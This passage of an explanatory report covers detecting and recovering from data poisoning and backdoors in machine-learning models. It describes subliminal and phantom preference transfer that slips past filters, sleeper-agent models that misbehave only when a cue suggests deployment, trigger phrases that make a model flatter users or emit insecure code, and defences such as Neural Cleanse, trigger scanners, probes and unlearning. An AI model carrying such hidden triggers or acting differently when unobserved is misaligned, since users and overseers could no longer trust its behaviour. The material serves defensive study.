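*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) applies the same idea to models that summarise documents, where poison might consist of favourable articles paired with unfavourable summaries. It trains a model on the suspect data, then averages each example's influence over 1,000 clean documents. The method assumes that poison has an unusually large effect because the model must learn something from it that the rest of the data contradicts. With a fast approximation, scoring the data for a 400-million-parameter model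 takes less than an hour on one graphics processor.

Tran and colleagues note that influence functions don't directly apply to backdoors, because a backdoored model makes no extra errors on typical test examples. The developer needs to have seen the bad behaviour at least once before tracing which examples caused it, so influence methods are more useful for an investigation than for a first search. They also take too much computation to run casually on a pretraining corpus, since computing the loss gradient $\nabla L$ for every document takes about as much work as training on the whole corpus once more.

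### Preferences passed on through unrelated data

All these filters look for something in the examples themselves. In 2025 Alex Cloud and others reported a case, which they called subliminal learning, where there seemed to be nothing to find. They told a "teacher" model to be obsessed with, say, cats and had it continue lists of numbers. The lists never mentioned cats, but a "student" model fine-tuned on them sometimes named cats as its favourite animal.

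The original effect largely disappeared when the teacher and the student came from different model families, so an outsider would have needed to use the same model as the victim. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. That explanation is hard to check for the strongest early results, which came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, because the company doesn't publish how the service trains models.

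Later work weakened the first limit. In *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a teacher model with a hidden preference for a country, a religion or a politician answered ordinary questions. The researchers discarded every answer in which a keyword search or a model judge found a reference to the subject. Students from several other model families still acquired the preference. To test for it, the researchers asked each student 50 versions of a question about its favourite country, leader or religion and counted how often it named the subject. Students trained on clean answers almost never did.

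None of the filters in the main test flagged more than 6% of the poisoned examples. Even a judge that knew the subject and exactly how the attack worked flagged between 1.4% and 5.8% of them. A judge without that knowledge flagged at most 1.2% of the poisoned examples, but 7.8% of a clean dataset. The same kinds of filter had caught every example of a conventional backdoor with a fixed trigger. The next table shows how often the student GPT-4.1 mini named the subject after training on the filtered data.

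| Treatment of the data | Catholicism | Ronald Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% removed at random | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Judge that knew the attack | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Every answer paraphrased | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |

With 50 questions, differences of about ten points may be due to chance. Paraphrasing had a larger effect on three of the four subjects, but Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal, and the preference survived. The rows for clustering and spectral signatures are not quite a fair test of those methods, because the researchers took the features from a general-purpose language model rather than one trained on the poisoned answers.

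The experiments have other limits. The answers were all short, the planted bias (a liking for a country) was mild, and no human reviewers checked the data for a pattern. In the main tests every example came from the biased teacher, which matters because this attack depended on the percentage of poisoned examples. Two thousand poisoned answers in a set of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. Souly and colleagues, by contrast, found that a fixed number was enough for the backdoors they studied.

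Someone who buys or downloads synthetic data may therefore learn very little about the model that wrote it from reading the examples. The provenance record should include the model's name, its version and the full instructions it received, and the developer should be able to regenerate a sample from them. Mixing sources should also help. If Larkspur took its conversations in equal parts from five independent generators, each would supply only 20% of the data. Whether 20% is low enough probably depends on the preference and the student, since the effect's strength varied a lot between subjects.

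### An order of use

Cheap filters should come first, so that the slow ones have less to read. For a fine-tuning set like Larkspur's, the engineer could work in this order:

1. Remove duplicates, broken files and examples of absurd length, and note which contributor or source they came from.
2. Run the outlier and quality filters, and read a sample of what they flag before deleting anything. If most of it is legitimate, the threshold is wrong.
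3. If the data have labels, check them against a model that never trained on them.
4. Compare the share of flagged examples by source. One contributor with 15% flagged, where the others have 2%, is more informative than any single example.
5. For labelled data, train a throwaway model and run the spectral method or activation clustering on its features.
6. Have a language model review what remains suspicious, and let a person decide.
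7. Keep the removed examples in quarantine with the reason for each removal, so that a colleague can reverse a mistake or recognise the same poison in another dataset.

Influence methods belong in this list only after someone has seen the model misbehave. A developer can apply the first, second and fourth steps to an entire pretraining corpus, but has to limit model review to a small part of it.

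### False alarms and random reading

Suppose a filter catches 80% of poisoned conversations and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones. In a dataset of 50,000 conversations, 50 of them poisoned, it flags 40 poisoned conversations and about 1,000 clean ones. At a minute each, a person can read all the flagged conversations in about two and a half working days.

In a corpus of a billion documents that includes 250 poisoned ones, the same filter flags 200 of the poisoned documents and 20 million clean ones. Only one flagged document in 100,000 is poisoned. For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the filter could wrongly flag no more than one clean document in five million. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about the document collections that chatbots search, and recommends its own detector only as a first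 stage.

The developer could delete all 20 million without reading them. This would leave 50 poisoned documents, and Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor failed even with 100. A filter can therefore stop an attack even when nearly everything it flags is harmless, at least until the attacker plants five times as many documents. Losing 2% of the text would hardly matter if the loss were spread evenly, but filters tend to remove whole kinds of writing. FineWeb's filter kept only 0.3% of the technical documentation. A developer should check the losses by language and subject before accepting them.

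Reading documents at random avoids that bias but can't find poison this rare. With 250 poisoned documents in a billion, each document has a one in four million chance of being poisoned. A team that reads 10,000 has a chance of

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{250}{10^9}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.25\%$$

of seeing even one. For a 95% chance, it would have to read about 12 million. At a minute each, that is 200,000 hours, or more than a century of full-time work for one person. To find half of the 250, the team would have to read about half a billion.

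## Testing the trained model and recovering from poisoning

No filter will catch all the poison, and a developer who downloads a finished model never sees its training data. The remaining option is to test the model itself, but the traffic-sign experiments showed that the usual accuracy score does little to reveal a backdoor.

### Scores by group and tests of behaviour

Suppose Larkspur's trusted test set has 1,000 phishing messages, 20 of them fake tax refunds. A good filter catches 19 of the 20. If poison reduces that to seven, the overall catch rate falls by only 1.2 percentage points, which is within the firm's two-point limit. If the firm scores the fake tax refunds separately, it sees their catch rate fall from 95% to 35%.

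Small groups give noisy scores. A filter that really catches 95% of one kind of message will catch fewer than 16 out of 20 about once in 400 tests. If Larkspur scores 50 such groups, there is a 12% chance that at least one falls below 16 by chance, so the firm should test more messages of that kind before acting on a low score. It also has to choose the groups in advance, starting with the mistakes that would benefit an attacker most.

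The developer of an assistant should also test how it behaves in sensitive situations. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small model that learned to correct users who suggest a wrong answer, but to agree with them if a certain phrase comes first. Without the phrase, it still answered about 88% of questions correctly. A tester can repeat one request with a different date, language or user and look for answers that change without good reason. The tester can also run an agent on the same tasks in an isolated system and compare the commands the agent issues.

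Such tests find a backdoor only if they happen to include its trigger. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) notes that a trigger can be a writing style or a sentence structure. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites triggers made of short strings scattered through a conversation. It also cites a case where fine-tuning the model sets off the behaviour, so testing the downloaded model before fine-tuning it would not reveal the backdoor.

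Testing every possible trigger is impractical. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 33 trillion three-token strings, which would take over 1,000 years to test at 1,000 a second. But the tester may not need the exact string. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful replies, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

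### Neural Cleanse

For an image classifier, a developer can search for the trigger by calculation. *Neural Cleanse*, a 2019 paper by Wang, Yao and colleagues, describes a method based on the idea that a backdoor creates a shortcut into one class. Getting a model to classify any traffic sign as a speed limit sign normally takes large changes to the picture, but in a model with a backdoor into that class, a small patch is enough. The method looks for the smallest patch that would move any image into each class.

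A patch has a pattern $\Delta$ (the colours) and a mask $m$ (how far each pixel of the pattern covers the picture). It turns a picture $x$ into

$$x' = (1 - m) \cdot x + m \cdot \Delta.$$

For each class $y$, the program looks for the $m$ and $\Delta$ that minimise

$$\ell(y, f(x')) + \lambda |m|$$

over a set of clean pictures. The first term is small when the model $f$ puts the altered pictures in class $y$, and the second keeps the patch small.

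The program then checks whether any class needs an abnormally small patch. Say the patches for ten classes have sizes 12, 60, 70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100 and 110. The median is 82.5, and the typical (median) distance from it is 12.5. The anomaly index divides a class's own distance by 1.4826 times the typical one, so the smallest patch scores

$$\frac{82.5 - 12}{1.4826 \times 12.5} \approx 3.8.$$

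Wang and colleagues flag a class if its patch is small and the patch's index is above 2. The next smallest patch has a size of 60 and an index of 1.2, so its class is not flagged.

In tests on six backdoored classifiers, including two from another research group, and the clean version of each, every backdoored model scored above 3 and every clean one below 2. The method was less precise at identifying which class the attacker had chosen. In a model that recognised 1,283 faces, it flagged the right person and 23 others. That search took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor, or 1.3 hours with a shortcut. A full search of the more complicated models could take 17 days.

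In the two borrowed models, the patches the program found were six and eleven times smaller than the attacker's and in a different place. They still set off the backdoor, so a developer can use the method to show a model is unsafe without learning what the real trigger looks like.

The method assumes that the trigger is small, that it works on nearly any input, and that most classes are clean. It would not work on Larkspur's filter, which has only two classes, because two numbers are always equally far from their median. Both classes would score 0.67 however different their patches were. Language models can produce far too many different outputs to search for a trigger for each.

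### Recovering triggers from language models

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) avoids that search by extracting poisoned examples from the model itself. The scanner it describes, which Microsoft announced in February 2026, relies on the finding that backdoored models often memorise poisoned examples better than clean ones.

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens, and the model often writes out poisoned training examples, trigger included.
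2. It collects the strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It puts each string $x$ in front of a few ordinary questions and calculates a score.
4. It takes the ten strings with the lowest scores and checks whether any of them changes the model's replies drastically.

The score is an average over the questions of

$$\gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}},$$

where $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the balance. The first term is low if the string has little influence on how the model processes the question, which is typical of triggers because the model handles them almost separately. The second is low if the string makes the output very predictable, and the third if it makes the model's normal answer unlikely.

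Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Most had learned to respond to a trigger with one fixed hostile sentence, and six had learned to respond with insecure code.

| Model | Behaviour | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (270M) | Fixed sentence | 5 of 6 |
| Distill-Qwen (1.5B) | Fixed sentence | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed sentence | 12 of 12 |
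| Llama 3.1 (8B) | Fixed sentence | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Fixed sentence | 3 of 3 |
| Two models from Hugging Face (7B and 13B) | Fixed sentence | 2 of 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | Insecure code | 2 of 3 |

The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, a scanner with a 21% false-alarm rate would have a 5% chance of flagging none. As with filters for rare poison, even a much lower rate would matter on a dataset host. If ten of 10,000 models had backdoors, a 1% rate would produce about 100 false alarms.

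The detection rates also come from a narrow set of models. Of the 47 tested, the researchers made 45 by fine-tuning a handful of base models to plant two kinds of backdoor. The test therefore does not show whether the scanner would find a backdoor from pretraining, where a few hundred poisoned documents are spread through billions of others. The last step also needs a rule for what counts as a drastic change. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one rule for fixed sentences and another for insecure code, and a backdoor that makes a model favour one company would need a third.

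In the paper's tests, the scanner detected more of the models with fixed sentences than two earlier scanners, BAIT and ICLScan. The margin over BAIT is uncertain because the paper gives BAIT's detection rate on the 12 Phi-4-mini models as 92.3%, which matches 12 out of 13 models but no whole number out of 12.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists further limits of its scanner. The scanner needs the model's files, so customers who can only send prompts to the model can't use it. It works best on backdoors that produce fixed outputs, and it may miss triggers that developers plant to identify their own models. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that they concentrated on fixed triggers and that other triggers may depend on context.

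*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's basic assumption on a trigger of that kind, any message showing an obsession with Harry Potter. The backdoored model wrote 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The researchers did not run the whole scanner or its 510 settings, but with so little leaked poison, the scanner would have hardly any recurring strings to find.

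### Probes of a model's internal values

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal values while the model runs. It can detect when a backdoor becomes active, even if nobody has found the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes that, in models with planted backdoors, gave a triggered prompt a higher score than an ordinary one more than 99% of the time. Some of these probes were trained on general pairs of contrasting statements that did not contain the trigger.

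A probe can miss a backdoor if it doesn't measure the trigger's signal. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied Gaperon-8B, whose makers planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining: a nine-token Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French. Probes for the language of the text indicated English until late in the model's processing, because the trigger's signal travelled along a direction they did not measure. A probe for harmful requests could fail in a similar way, since *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found that a trigger makes a harmful request look much like a harmless one inside the model.

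Finding the internal features that respond to a trigger is also not enough to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched languages when triggered, and found features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. Turning many of them off rarely stopped the language switch, though turning off certain others did.

Removing whole components to disable a trigger could damage ordinary abilities, because both may rely on the same components. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) compared the ten attention heads (small processing units) most involved in the trigger with the ten most involved in choosing the output language. Their reported overlap corresponds to three to six shared heads, depending on the size of the Gaperon model.

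### What later training removes

*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and others, is the best-known evidence that backdoors persist. They built models that behaved well until a cue in the prompt, such as the year, suggested that the models were in real use. According to a summary by Bullwinkel and colleagues, fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the backdoors. Adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, even made them harder to detect. A likely reason the backdoors survived is that training mainly changes a model's replies to the kinds of prompt it contains, and the training prompts did not include the trigger.

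Newer results vary more. Fine-tuning on clean data nearly erased Souly and colleagues' Llama backdoor, but post-training on clean data barely affected the harmful command in Hu and colleagues' largest agent. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites targeted latent adversarial training, which perturbs the model's internal activations during training, so defenders don't have to guess the trigger. This method improved backdoor removal in the models tested. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* proposes planting a known backdoor and using the internal mechanisms it shares with an unknown one to remove both.

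Some repairs make the model less accurate. When Wang and colleagues tried an earlier method that deletes neurons with little role in normal classification, the accuracy of their traffic-sign model dropped quickly.

A developer therefore can't assume that ordinary safety training has removed a backdoor. Removal is also hard to confirm, because a developer who doesn't know the trigger sees the same behavior whether or not the backdoor is still there.

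### Unlearning known poison

Once a developer has found the poisoned examples, the reliable way to remove their effect is to train a new model without them. Unlearning is meant to achieve the same result with less computation by changing the existing model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on those examples. Researchers developed it partly because privacy laws let people demand the deletion of their data.

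Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods on an image classifier and on GPT-2, a language model with 355 million parameters. They gave each method a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. No method matched retraining against every kind of attack.

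In one test, 1,250 poisoned images (2.5% of the dataset) had lowered the classifier's general accuracy:

| Treatment | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 69.6% |
| Continue training on the clean images | 86.7% |
| SCRUB, which uses the old model as a teacher | 84.2% |
| Continue training only the last layers | 63.8% |
| Retrain only the last layers from scratch | 43.3% |
| Reverse the training steps for the poisoned images | 10.0% |
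| Retrain without the poison | 89.2% |

Continued training repaired most of this damage but typically failed against targeted errors. Reversing the training steps left the classifier here with 10% accuracy, no better than guessing among ten classes. The same method reduced targeted errors in the same kind of classifier, but not in GPT-2. A developer who picks a method because it worked on another model or against another attack may therefore get a useless result.

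Pawelczyk and colleagues also found that the usual check on unlearning can be misleading. It asks whether the model still treats the deleted examples as familiar, and most methods passed. For a stricter check, they added random noise $\xi$ of strength $\varepsilon$ to some training examples, ran the unlearning, and calculated

$$I = \frac{\langle g, \xi \rangle}{\varepsilon \|g\|},$$

where $g$ is the direction in which changing the original example would most increase the model's error. If the model has no trace of the noise, $I$ averages zero. None of the methods removed the trace completely from the image classifier.

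The researchers suggest two reasons why training on clean data may fail to undo poisoning. The first is that poison moves the parameters further than the same amount of clean data does, so a small budget of clean training can't reverse it. The second is that poison may move the parameters in a direction that clean examples barely affect, in which case more clean training doesn't move them back. They checked both ideas only on simple models.

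Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that developers often identify only part of the poison, and when they retrain on the remaining data, the new model learns the backdoor again. Their unlearning method works from a partial list of the poisoned data. It builds on SSD, one of the eight methods that Pawelczyk and colleagues tested. Schoepf and Foster report that it removes poison more effectively than SSD and cuts the average accuracy loss from 5.68 to 1.41 percentage points. Unlearning is therefore worth considering when the list is incomplete, but the finding that retraining works better with a complete list still stands.

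The closest evidence on wrong labels comes from *MUBox* (2025), which tested unlearning on an image classifier with 2,500 and 5,000 known flipped labels. One method coped with 2,500 but could not maintain the classifier's accuracy with 5,000. *Hard to Forget* (2021) showed that poisoned data can slow down some unlearning methods, so an attacker may also be able to delay recovery.

### The order of the response

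The response to an incident depends on records that the developer must have started to keep before it.

| Step | What the developer does | What must already exist |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop and freeze | Suspends retraining and automatic deletion, then copies the data and models | A list of every scheduled job that trains on the data or deletes it |
| 2. Fix the time window | Tests saved models to find the last good one and the first bad one | Dated models and a fixed test set |
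| 3. Trace the behaviour | Finds the examples that taught it, who supplied them and what else came from the same source | The source, date and labeller of every example, and the model behind every automatic decision |
| 4. Choose a remedy | Rolls back, unlearns or retrains | For rollback, an older clean model; for unlearning, a list of the poison; for retraining, the data, code and settings |
| 5. Retest | Repeats every test, including those that the bad model passed | The results of earlier good models |
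| 6. Notify | Tells users which versions are affected and which entries to delete | A list of who received each version, and a hash of every entry |

Investigators freeze training and routine deletion first because each new training run adds another suspect model and deletion can destroy the evidence. They establish the time window before tracing because it leaves less data to search.

### A mislabelled batch at Larkspur

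Suppose Larkspur has started keeping these records. The first time it scores its filter by group, the filter catches only seven of the 20 fake tax refunds. The firm stops the weekly retraining and the job that deletes ordinary mail after 90 days.

An engineer has a saved filter from each of the past 52 weeks and tests one from the middle of the year, then one from the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Six tests are enough to find the week the problem began if it appeared once and stayed. The last good filter is 15 weeks old, from just before the bought labels entered training.

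The labelling company's log shows that labellers could pick their own work. One account labelled 150 of the 200 fake tax refunds and marked 110 of them "legitimate". The log can't show whether this was an attack or a misunderstanding, but either way the firm has to check the account's other 1,850 labels. It reads a random 150 of these and finds no errors, so probably fewer than 2% of the 1,850 are wrong.

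Removing the 110 labels would not be enough, because the bad filter has since produced more wrong labels. About 20 fake tax-refund emails arrive each day, and the filter has been letting 13 through, which adds up to 1,170 over 90 days. Customers reported 290, and the other 880 went into the training data as ordinary mail. A filter retrained without the original 110 would still learn from those 880 that fake tax-refund emails are legitimate. To find them, someone has to read all the recent tax-refund mail that nobody reported, including about 630 genuine messages.

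All this reading comes to about 1,800 messages. At a minute each it takes 30 hours, or $1,500 at $50 an hour. Here are the firm's choices, with invented costs:

| Choice | Ready in | Cost | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold all tax-refund mail that the filter would release | An hour | 20 more messages a day for the analysts | The filter is still poisoned |
| Roll back 15 weeks | Minutes | Almost nothing to carry out | The old filter misses newer phishing |
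| Unlearn the bad labels | About five days | $1,500 for reading, $1,200 for an engineer, $6 for computing | Some of the effect may remain |
| Retrain on corrected data | About three days | $1,500 for reading, $60 for computing | Any wrong labels that nobody found stay in |

Rolling back to the old filter would let more phishing through overall. Suppose Larkspur receives 1,000 phishing messages a day and that, excluding fake tax refunds, the current filter catches 95% of them and the old one 88%. The old filter would stop 12 more fake refund messages a day but let through 69 more messages of other kinds. If the poison had ruined the whole filter, rolling back at once would be right.

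Unlearning would save Larkspur $54 of computing but cost $1,200 of an engineer's time, and it needs the same list of bad labels as retraining. Larkspur should hold the tax-refund mail now, since its analysts can handle 20 more messages a day, and retrain once the labels are correct. But a developer whose training run costs $50 million would save $45 million if unlearning took 10% of the computation. That developer has good reason to try unlearning, but should keep the behaviour blocked by other means until tests show that it has gone.

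The new filter has to catch fake refunds and still deliver genuine mail from the tax office. Larkspur should also repeat all its other tests, because deleting data can do harm. *Hidden Poison*, by Di, Douglas and colleagues, describes an attack in which the poison has little effect until the attacker asks the developer to remove part of the data that came with it.

Larkspur then notifies the labelling company, whose other clients may have bought labels from the same account, and the customers who received the fake refunds. If it had published the 60,000 labelled messages as an open dataset, it would also have to release a corrected version with the hashes of the 110 bad entries, so people could find them in their own copies. It couldn't contact everyone who had downloaded the old version, so it should leave that version's page online with a warning at the top.
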